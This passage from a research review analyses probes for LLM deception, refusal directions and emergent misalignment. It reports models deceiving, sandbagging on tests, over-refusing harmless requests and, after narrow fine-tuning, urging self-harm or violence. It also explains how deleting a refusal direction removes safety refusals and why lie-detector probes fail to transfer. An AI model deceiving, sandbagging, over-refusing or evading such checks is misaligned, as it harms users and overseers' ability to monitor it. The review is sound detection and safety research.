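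von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated the falsehood from the prompt. They had Llama-3.3-70B answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first each answer followed the prompt that had produced it. They then placed both answers after the character's prompt, so that a probe could no longer rely on the prompt.

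A third test compared the probe's scores for correct answers that ignore an instruction and wrong answers that follow it. For example, when the question asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, the correct answer is "(13)" and the obedient one is "[11]". The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers as more honest than wrong ones.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same prompt | Correct but disobedient |
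|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and dishonest instructions (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| Simple facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Simple facts plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on instructions fell below chance once the two answers shared a prompt. An older probe built from nearly the same pairs, but with principal components instead of logistic regression, still scored 0.824, so such training data don't make this failure inevitable. The last row shows a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues. Its perfect score on the third test is unsurprising because its training data include orders that conflict with the truth.

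The other probes in the table misclassified most correct answers that disobeyed instructions as lies. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that chat models learn to treat honesty as one of their rules, so a direction for dishonesty can overlap with one for breaking rules. However, their persona test defines lying broadly, counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant would say, even when the model is openly playing a flat-earther. A probe for intent to deceive could reasonably give such a statement a low score.

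### Counting principal components

Kumar also counts dimensions, by training probes on only the top principal components of the activations.

| Components | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| 3 | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.977 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| 50 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Full linear probe | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

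The full linear probe in the last row is a single direction, and it separates honest from deceptive replies almost perfectly. This conflicts with Kumar's conclusion that these results "decisively" reject the idea that deception is a single direction. The first row shows only that the direction of greatest variance is not the one that best separates the two kinds of reply.

A signal confined to a single direction can produce the same pattern. Suppose the averages for honest and deceptive replies differ by 0.6 standard deviations along the first component and by 1.6 along each of the next four, with independent noise. The first component alone gives an AUROC of 0.66. All five together give 0.99, because the gaps combine to √(0.6² + 4 × 1.6²) = 3.3 standard deviations. These figures are close to those for the 27B model, yet the two classes differ only along the direction between their averages.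 Five is the number of high-variance components needed to approximate that direction.

In a second test, Kumar checks whether any component of the differences between deceptive and honest activations stands out from chance. To set the chance baseline, Kumar reverses the sign of randomly chosen differences and recalculates the components, repeating this 1,000 times. No component stood out in any of the three datasets, and Kumar concludes that the signal consists of many weak features with no coherent subspace.

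The test seems unable to detect the structure it looks for. If dᵢ is the difference for question i and m is the average difference, principal component analysis normally uses the covariance matrix

C = (1/n) Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ − mmᵀ.

Reversing the sign of dᵢ leaves dᵢdᵢᵀ unchanged, but random reversals bring the average m close to zero. The comparison data therefore have at least about as much variance as the real data in every direction. A strong, consistent shift from honest to deceptive makes m large, which lowers the variance of the real data relative to the comparison data and makes the test less likely to find anything. Kumar's published ratios fit this explanation: the largest real component was always between 0.80 and 1.00 times the threshold.

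### Transfer between datasets and styles

Kumar's transfer results are better evidence against a single deception direction. Besides the factual questions, the study uses a dataset of role-playing scenarios and MASK, a dataset in which the model's answer contradicts its belief. Each probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the dataset it was trained on. The results on the other datasets were as follows.

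| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Role-play | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
| Factual questions | MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | Factual questions | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| Role-play | MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| MASK | Factual questions | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| MASK | Role-play | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

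A probe that tracked deception in general couldn't score as low as 0.147. But the results don't show how many dimensions deception has, because the probes may be detecting different accidental features of each dataset. The results also don't rule out a single direction that works on all three datasets, since training a probe on only one of them wouldn't favour that direction.

Each probe used the layer that was best for its own training data, which might explain some of the failures. Kumar retrained the probes for the 12B and 27B models at the best layer for the test data and found no improvement on average. This check is hard to rely on because its average transfer scores before retraining, 0.711 and 0.602, don't match the averages of the scores in the table, 0.575 and 0.418.

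Probes also failed when the models answered in a different style, such as that of a pirate, a small child or a robot. Across eight styles, the probes trained on factual questions had average AUROCs of 0.652, 0.759, 0.609 and 0.485, from the smallest model to the largest. Kumar then added examples in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four, where the average AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model.

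The second experiment, in which the 27B model's score rose from 0.485 to 0.983, changed the layer as well as the variety of the training data. At the new layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the unseen ones. Varied training therefore added about 0.06, and the change of layer probably accounts for most of the rest. Kumar's claim that the largest model's failures came entirely from narrow training data is too strong. Even the improved probe may be detecting the instruction to lie, since every style came with such an instruction.

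### Choosing components that transfer

A probe trained on one kind of deception might transfer better to others if it used only certain dimensions of the activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026), by Yoo and Skapars, tests this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained probes on 231 Roleplaying examples and tested them on the two insider trading datasets and Sandbagging. They also calculated the top 100 principal components of the Roleplaying activations and looked for a small subset that would improve transfer.

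Their search starts with no components and repeatedly adds the one that most improves AUROC on the test dataset, until the gain falls to 0.001 or less. The probe's weights always come from Roleplaying, but the choice of components uses labels from the test dataset. To avoid scoring the method on the examples used to choose components, they made the choice on four fifths of each dataset and measured AUROC on the rest. The search selected an average of 15 components for Insider Trading Report, 8 for Insider Trading Confirm and 14 for Sandbagging.

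| Test dataset | Ordinary Roleplaying probe | Components chosen with test labels | Components chosen by a language model | Probe trained on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider Trading Report | 0.706 | 0.929 | 0.881 | 0.936 |
| Insider Trading Confirm | 0.874 | – | – | 0.950 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.832 | 0.662 | 0.869 |

Dashes mark results that appear only in a chart. On Insider Trading Confirm, the highest-variance components did as well as the same number of chosen components, but on the other two datasets they did much worse. Choosing the components with the largest weights in the Roleplaying probe worked no better than using the whole activation. Choosing those with the largest weights in a probe trained on the test dataset worked well on Insider Trading Report but did worse than chance on Sandbagging.

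Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists. The number of components, 8 to 15, doesn't measure its dimension, since the final probe is again a single direction within them. More seriously, the search could succeed even if the two kinds of deception had nothing in common.

Suppose the averages for honest and deceptive replies differ by 0.3 standard deviations on each of 100 components. The difference has the same sign in both datasets on 50 components and opposite signs on the other 50. The two datasets' deception directions are then at right angles, and the Roleplaying probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on the test dataset. Keeping only the 50 components where the signs agree, with their weights unchanged, raises its AUROC to 0.93, compared with 0.98 for a probe trained on the test dataset. Using separate examples for the final score doesn't prevent this increase, because the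 signs are the same throughout the test dataset.

The chosen components also differ between datasets. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full dataset, the sets for Report and Sandbagging shared three components, Confirm and Sandbagging shared two, and Report and Confirm shared none. This total of five is close to the roughly four expected from random sets of the same sizes. Either each kind of deception requires different components, or so many sets work that the search's choice among them is almost arbitrary.

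The third column of scores is more convincing because it uses no test labels. Yoo and Skapars showed a language model the Roleplaying examples at the two extremes of each component and asked it to describe how they differed and rate how useful that difference would be for detecting other kinds of deception. They kept the 19 components that got the highest rating in two rounds. One of these separates replies that give details from replies that deny or deflect. Using the 19 components closed 78% of the gap between the ordinary probe and the search on Insider Trading Report, but only 25% on Sandbagging. They also beat the top 19 by variance and the other 81 components. A comparison with random sets of 19 would be useful too, since a smaller set could help just by reducing overfitting to 231 examples.

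Yoo and Skapars acknowledge that they ran no causal test, such as removing the selected components while the model was running, so the model might not use those components to deceive.

### Linear, two-dimensional and quadratic probes

If detecting deception required several dimensions or a curved boundary, a more flexible probe should transfer better than a linear one. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compares a linear probe with two alternatives. The first follows Bürger and colleagues in projecting activations onto two directions, for truth and polarity, before classifying them. The second is quadratic, so it can also use products of pairs of neuron activations.

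For this comparison, they trained the probes on honest replies and outright fabrications, and tested them on four kinds of lie. In the first, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In the second, it hides that it has information about the user's gender. In the third, it picks a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in a harmful context, and in the fourth, it denies having dangerous knowledge. The table gives the probes' AUROC on activations from about two thirds of the way through the layers of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, a language model with 24 billion parameters.

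| Kind of lie | Linear | Two-dimensional | Quadratic | Trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Hidden gender information | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Denial of dangerous knowledge | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The linear probe scored 0.47 averaged over this layer and an earlier one, the two-dimensional probe 0.48 and the quadratic probe 0.42, while probes trained on the same kind of lie scored 0.93. Those last probes read activations after a follow-up question about whether the reply was deceptive, so their score isn't strictly a ceiling for the others. In Gemma-2-27B, with omissions and exaggerations added to the training data, the quadratic probe did slightly better than the other two, but all three stayed near chance on average. Moustafa and colleagues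 didn't test whether such differences were statistically significant.

Extra flexibility therefore did little to fix transfer. Although the linear probe's average was near 0.5, it was far from guessing on some datasets. Reversing its output on denials of dangerous knowledge would raise its AUROC from 0.13 to 0.87. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. The probe may instead be detecting broken rules, as in the test with square brackets. A chat model's training discourages it from admitting to dangerous knowledge, while a false denial resembles a normal refusal.

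Training on more varied lies didn't reliably help either. In a separate comparison of linear probes, training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations wasn't the best choice for any of the four test datasets, and the best choice depended on the dataset and layer. Variety seems to help when it breaks a false association, such as the one between lying and obeying an instruction, which a mixture of lie types doesn't necessarily do.

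### Erasing deception and changing behaviour

Repeated erasure has produced much higher counts than the component experiments. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had models argue for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and trained probes to tell the arguments apart. They then applied INLP, which repeatedly deletes probe directions, and reported about 20 deception directions in Qwen 2.5 3B and nearly 100 in Qwen 2.5 14B. As with gender in word embeddings, these figures are the number of deletion rounds, not the number of dimensions the signal occupies.

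A probe may also rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied Bürger and colleagues' truth probe to Gemma-2-9B while the model was under instructions to label statements wrongly. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's answer switched 13% of the answers between "True" and "False". Removing 16 that mattered mainly to the probe switched 6%, and removing 16 random ones switched 1%. The removals didn't make the model more honest, however. In a test of 800 statements, removing the features that mattered to both changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", regardless of which was correct.

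Bajwa and Poesio also found that steering affected a model's judgements of deception differently from its own behaviour. They pushed activations along the difference of means between the dishonest and honest conversations. When the model judged whether someone else's reply in Roleplaying was deceptive, a push of twice the gap between the classes moved its judgement of honest replies about 35% of the way towards its judgement of deceptive ones. When the model wrote its own replies, which another language model rated for deceptiveness, the ratings moved by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. The strongest pushes in either direction also made the text much less coherent. Each rating is an average over only 24 replies, and nobody checked the ratings against human judgement, so the experiments could have missed a modest effect on behaviour.

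## Refusal: one direction or several

Chat models learn during training to refuse harmful requests, and they sometimes refuse harmless ones too, which researchers call over-refusal. Refusal is in one respect easier to study than truth or deception, because researchers can see whether a model has refused. Much of the evidence therefore comes from changing activations and counting refusals, whereas most of the evidence on truth comes from probes.

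### The single refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and calculated the difference between the mean activations for the two sets, at every layer and at each chat template token after the instruction (the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the reply begins). Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a small validation set without changing much else.

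In all 13 models, deleting the direction from the activations made the model refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B replied to a request for three benefits of yoga that it could not provide them because yoga can be dangerous.

The deletion result is evidence that refusing harmful requests depends on this direction. It is more informative than the truth erasures in earlier sections, because the *LEACE* theorem predicts only that linear probes will fail, not what the model will write. The researchers, who call their result an existence proof, picked this direction from many candidates because it worked, so the result doesn't show that no other direction matters.

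They also acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. One can't tell from their data which it represents, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones.

### Harmfulness without refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied mismatched cases, in which a model answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. They used three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and read activations at two tokens, the last one in the user's instruction and the last one in the template after it. At each token, they averaged the activations for harmful requests the model had refused and, separately, for harmless requests it had answered. They then checked which average the activations from the mismatched cases resembled more.

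| Request | At the end of the instruction | At the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, but the model answered | Closer to harmful, refused | Closer to harmless, answered |
| Harmless, but the model refused | Closer to harmless, answered | Closer to harmful, refused |

The activations therefore group mainly by harmfulness at the first token and by the model's response at the second. In Llama 2, the grouping by response appeared only in later layers.

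Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the first token and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either could make a model refuse a harmless request, so they devised a test in which the two should have opposite effects. After a harmless instruction, they added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to which the model would normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it as "No".

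The harmfulness result is convincing, because a push that only made the model less willing to help would not produce "Certainly". The refusal result is weaker. "No" is both the correct answer and a natural way to start a refusal, so the push could have made the request seem more harmful to the model without changing its answer.

The separation matters for monitoring because the direction that best predicts a refusal is not always the best one for detecting a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues found that some prompts designed to get around a model's safety training weaken the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. A detector based on the harmfulness signal performed at least as well as Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content. The harmfulness directions also varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did.

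### Concept cones

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They required that adding more of a direction should steadily increase the probability of refusal, and that deleting it should stop refusals of harmful requests without changing replies to harmless ones.

They then looked for whole regions in which every direction has both properties. Their concept cone of dimension N consists of all the combinations

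r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λᵢ ≥ 0 and at least one above zero,

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other. In two dimensions, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between b₁ and b₂. The weights can't be negative because −b₁ would make refusal less likely.

To find out how many dimensions a cone could have, the researchers trained cones of increasing dimension, drew 256 random directions from each, and tested the effect of deleting each direction. They report cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. The least effective directions got steadily worse as the cone gained dimensions, so five is not a sharp limit. In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported cones with more dimensions than smaller Qwen models did.

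A five-dimensional cone doesn't by itself show that the model uses five dimensions to decide whether to refuse. Suppose the later layers respond only to the component along one direction v, and each of the five b's has a cosine of 1/√5, or 0.45, with v. Every direction in the cone then has a cosine of at least 0.45 with v, so adding any of them can cause a refusal, with a push at most 2.2 times as large as the one needed along v. The deletion results are harder to explain this way, since deleting one of the b's would remove only a fifth of a signal along v. The cone is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses several dimensions than five directions that could only induce refusals would be.

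### Why directions at right angles can still interact

Five directions at right angles might seem to be five separate mechanisms. If b₁ and b₂ are at right angles, deleting b₂ from an activation x leaves its component along b₁ unchanged:

b₁ · [x − (x·b₂)b₂] = b₁ · x.

But this holds only at the point of deletion. The next layer computes its output from the altered activation, so it may add less along b₁ than it otherwise would. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this with the difference of means and a second refusal direction at right angles to it: on 128 harmful instructions, deleting either direction weakened the other in later layers.

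They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions meet it if deleting either one doesn't change the activation's cosine similarity with the other at any layer. They searched for refusal directions with a penalty on such changes, and found several that were nearly independent of the difference of means and of each other. Each had a much larger effect than a random direction, although the effect shrank as they found more. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting several together had a larger effect than deleting one.

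Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. Their evidence supports several independent signals, but those signals could still feed into the same later step. If a late layer adds two signals and the sum determines whether the model refuses, deleting one signal changes the outcome and leaves the other intact. The researchers also trained all the directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have limited how different the mechanisms could be.

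### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, collected prompts for 11 kinds of refusal. Six concern safety or content rules, such as those on hate speech, crime and professional advice. Two concern things the model can't do, including requests that treat it as a person, and two concern requests too incomplete or ambiguous to answer. The last kind is over-refusal. For each kind, the researchers calculated a difference of means from 32 prompts that called for a refusal and 32 harmless ones, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

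In Gemma 2 9B, the refusal directions for hate speech and crime had a cosine similarity of 0.92, while those for general safety and incomplete requests had a cosine similarity of 0.13. Directions calculated from different samples of the same kind of refusal had average similarities of at least 0.97, so sampling noise doesn't explain the lower similarities between kinds. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content rules and the other for requests the model couldn't carry out or understand.

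All but one of the 55 cosines between different kinds were positive, but this does not show that the kinds partly share a direction. The researchers used the same pool of harmless prompts for nearly all the directions, which alone tends to make the cosines positive. Suppose the averages for two kinds of refused request and for the harmless prompts are all equally far apart. The three points then form an equilateral triangle, so the directions from the harmless average to the other two are 60 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.5, even if the two kinds of request have nothing in common.

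Joad and colleagues' main evidence comes from steering. They added each direction at several strengths and counted refusals on 100 harmful or otherwise unsuitable requests, which the model should refuse, and 100 harmless ones. The table gives results for six of the directions in Gemma 2 9B. Each cell shows the share of unsuitable requests refused, followed by the share of harmless requests refused.

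| Direction | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 95% / 22% | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Professional advice | 94% / 29% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Over-refusal | 96% / 24% | 95% / 65% | 100% / 96% | 100% / 98% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95% / 24% | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
| Unsupported requests | 89% / 22% | 91% / 38% | 95% / 69% | 99% / 96% |
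| Incomplete requests | 94% / 20% | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

Some directions need a larger push than others, but all of them eventually make the model refuse almost everything. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control, with nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Even at the lowest strength, the model refused at least 89% of the requests it should refuse, so the directions could differ only slightly on that measure. The paper also gives results for weaker pushes on Llama 3 8B, but these are hard to use because the reported accuracies don't follow from the reported refusal rates. In Qwen 7B, steering along the direction for incomplete requests had almost no effect, leaving the refusal and over-refusal rates near 50%, where they had started.

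The directions differed more clearly in the kind of refusal they produced. Joad and colleagues steered each model on 25 prompts per direction and had a language model classify the replies. With the direction for requests that treat the model as a person, all of Gemma's refusals cited its own limitations. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of them treated the prompt as unclear. In one sample reply with this direction, the model said it couldn't understand the user and asked for more context. Llama's refusals differed less between directions, and 48% of those produced with the first of these directions cited safety.

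### What remains after a deletion

Deleting a direction separates the kinds of refusal more clearly than adding one. Joad and colleagues deleted a direction derived from safety prompts and tested Gemma on prompts it had refused before the deletion. Gemma still refused 34–45% of the prompts in each of the four categories about its abilities or unclear requests, compared with 0–15% in the other categories. The non-safety refusals therefore depended partly on the safety direction and partly on something else. The results for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret because the researchers chose prompts that Gemma had refused.

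The outcome also depends heavily on the method used to estimate the direction. When the researchers deleted the 11 directions one at a time in Gemma, ten of them changed less than 5% of refusals and the other changed 14%. So deleting a direction may have little effect even if adding it can make the model refuse nearly everything.

The paper's main text reports that a single direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds affected most refusals in every model. Its appendix gives much lower averages for such mixtures, between 27% and 46% depending on the model and mixture size. The higher figures in the main text match those the appendix lists for directions computed in other ways. The evidence that all 11 kinds share a single direction is therefore weaker than the main text suggests.

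Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared across 11 kinds of refusal. For each kind, they ranked an autoencoder's 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused requests than on harmless requests the model answered. In each of three layers of Gemma, about 880 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 kinds. Other features were specific to a few kinds, such as one for requests to predict stock prices and another for requests to translate audio. The researchers describe this as a shared core with a tail of specialised features.

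An overlap of 88% is far above the 6% two random lists would share, but it may overstate the size of the core. Only a small fraction of an autoencoder's features are active at each token, so a list of 1,000 may include many with a difference close to zero. Features that tie at zero could appear on every list just because the ranking breaks ties the same way each time. Steering with the average direction of only the top ten features for each kind is a better test. This also raised both refusal and over-refusal, while randomly chosen features had much weaker effects.

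### Over-refusal and the limits of counting variance

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares over-refusal with the refusal of harmful requests in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The over-refusals are refusals of harmless tasks on alarming text, such as judging the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" The main dataset has 48 over-refusals, all from sentiment analysis and translation, and 75 refusals of harmful requests.

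For each group, the researchers counted how many principal components were needed to explain 80% of the variance in the activations. Over-refusal needed more components throughout the middle layers, so they conclude that it occupies a higher-dimensional subspace. Over-refusal had fewer examples, but this doesn't explain the higher count, since a smaller sample usually lowers it.

But this count measures how much the activations within a group differ from each other, not how many dimensions carry refusal. Principal component analysis starts by subtracting the group's average. If refusal shifts every activation in the group by the same vector, the subtraction removes that shift completely, however large it is. The remaining variation comes from the task, the topic, the wording and anything else that differs between prompts, along with any differences in the refusal signal itself. A high count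 therefore doesn't show that refusal is high-dimensional, and the few components behind a low count might have nothing to do with refusal.

A second measure in the same paper is more relevant because it uses the shift itself. Maskey and colleagues calculated a separate refusal direction for each of the 12 tasks in a larger dataset, then measured how much of those directions a single direction could capture.

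| Model | Over-refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 67% | 74% |

Over-refusal varies more between tasks in all three models, but the researchers acknowledge that the gap is large only in Llama. All but one of the tasks produced fewer than 20 over-refusals, and estimating directions from so few examples adds noise, which also lowers the share.

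Over-refusal and refusal of harmful requests seem to share a component that affects behaviour. When Maskey and colleagues deleted Llama's direction for refusing harmful requests, over-refusals fell from 55% to 25% and refusals of harmful requests fell from 65% to 20%. They stress that the deletion removed fewer over-refusals than refusals of harmful requests. Relative to the starting rates, however, over-refusals fell by 55% and refusals of harmful requests by 69%, which are not very far apart for a single run.

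### Many representations and one decision

A model can represent different reasons to refuse along different directions, even if those directions all have the same effect on whether it refuses. Suppose a model stores a signal h for harm and a signal c for requests beyond its abilities along perpendicular directions, and refuses whenever h + c is above 3. It refuses both a request for help with a crime (h = 5, c = 0) and a request to transcribe a recording (h = 0, c = 5). Adding 5 units along either direction makes it refuse any harmless request, so this test does not distinguish the two directions. Deleting the harm direction distinguishes them, because it stops the first refusal but not the second.

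In this example, the model represents h and c in two dimensions, but its decision whether to refuse depends only on the sum h + c, which is one dimension. A probe trained to predict refusals could use that sum alone and be right every time, but it couldn't tell the two reasons apart.

Steering experiments that only count refusals tend to find a single control because they reduce each reply to yes or no. This is nearly unavoidable for small pushes. If p(x) is the probability of refusal for an activation x, a small push εr changes it by about ε∇p(x)·r, where ∇p(x) points in the direction in which the probability rises fastest. Any r with a positive component along ∇p(x) therefore makes refusal more likely.

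None of these studies directly tested the stronger claim that ∇p(x) points the same way for every prompt, as it does in the example. The independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found give some reason to doubt it. Arditi and colleagues found that one direction can control much of a model's refusal of harmful requests, but the differences between kinds of refusal and the separate harmfulness signal show that the model represents more than one thing when it refuses.

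## Emergent misalignment and changes confined to one direction

Refusal is a single decision, so it is perhaps unsurprising that one direction can control much of it. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning (further training) on narrow harmful data makes a model misbehave on subjects outside that data. It is a harder test of whether one direction can control behaviour, because many behaviours change at once.

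Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by fine-tuning GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and advocated human eradication. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course.

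The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that 20% of the original model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. Most later studies use the same eight questions. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

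Models with the same overall rate of misaligned answers can behave differently. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They expressed each change as a share of the largest possible increase. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on the eight standard questions, the largest difference between them on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, compared with 0.07 when the same model was retested on different samples of questions. If every dataset pushed a model along the same direction by a different amount, models with the same rate should behave alike. But many of these pairs started from different models, which could respond differently to the same change.

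### Rank-one adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to some of its weight matrices. If a matrix W turns an activation x into Wx, a rank-one adapter changes the result to

W′x = Wx + s(a·x)b,

where a and b are trained vectors and s is a constant. The adapter reads how far x lies along a, then writes a multiple of b. The change to this matrix's output always lies along b, whatever the input, and only its size and sign vary. An adapter of rank r adds r such terms. For a matrix with 5,120 inputs and 5,120 outputs, a rank-one adapter trains 10,240 numbers instead of 26 million.

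In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed that a single rank-one adapter can cause emergent misalignment. They also released the datasets that most later studies use, which contain bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless recommendations about extreme sports. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues repeated the experiment by training a single rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the financial data, and misalignment again rose sharply.

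Rao and colleagues only partly confirmed Turner and colleagues' report of an abrupt turn in the adapter's vectors during training. They saw one during the first round of bad data, but not when they reversed the misalignment with good data. The reversal took only about 40 examples, and further bad data did not bring the misalignment back. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again.

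*Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) compared adapters of different ranks on the insecure code data. It also measured how closely the change in the model's activations followed a "persona direction", which is the mean activation for misaligned replies minus the mean for aligned replies. The term comes from earlier work with sparse autoencoders. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

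| Fine-tuning | Misaligned replies | Cosine with the persona direction |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 10.4% | +0.17 |
| Rank 8 | 7.4% | – |
| Rank 32 | 5.1% | +0.11 |
| Rank 64 | 1.3% | +0.05 |
| All weights | 0.3% | −0.10 |

The smallest adapters caused the most misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that an adapter with little capacity can't learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens a general tendency the model already has. They suggest that an adapter with more capacity can learn the narrow skill instead. But in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, the same data produced misalignment rates of at most about 2%, whatever the adapter's rank.

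Fine-tuning all the weights on bad medical advice gave a different result. It made about 22% of replies misaligned, but much of the misalignment disappeared when Drake and Eberstadt kept only the largest few components of the weight change. It returned gradually as they restored more components. Emergent misalignment can therefore result from either a rank-one change or one spread over many directions. Finding the smallest adapter that produces the behaviour shows the minimum rank needed, but not how many directions other fine-tuning uses.

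### Whether models share the direction

*Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, is the main source for the claim that different datasets lead to the same direction. They extracted a direction from each misaligned model with a difference of means, much as Drake and Eberstadt later did. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), by Li, Dai and colleagues, reports that directions from models trained on different datasets mostly had cosines above 0.8. Soligo and colleagues also found that removing a direction taken from one model suppressed misalignment in others.

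The removal result is better evidence than the cosines. If two directions have a cosine of 0.8, deleting one leaves 60% of the length of a shift along the other, as with the truth directions. If the deletion still suppresses misalignment, most of what matters for behaviour is probably in the part the two directions share.

Li and colleagues suspected that the agreement arose because the datasets all consist of advice, so they trained models on other kinds of data and compared the resulting directions. The aesthetic data in the table consist of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

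| Model | Training datasets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes written as code | −0.12 |

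Low cosines are weak evidence that directions are separate, as the work on truth showed, so the removal test matters more here too. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned replies 4.5% of the time. Deleting its own direction reduced this to 1.3%, but deleting the insecure code model's direction raised it to 15.3%. This increase could be explained by activations whose component along the deleted direction was on the aligned side, because removing that component pushes them towards misalignment. Li and colleagues list no result for deleting a random direction, so general damage from the deletion could also have contributed.

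Drake and Eberstadt did include that control. Deleting their medical model's own direction in the most effective layers lowered its misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%, but deleting a random direction or the direction from insecure code did not lower it.

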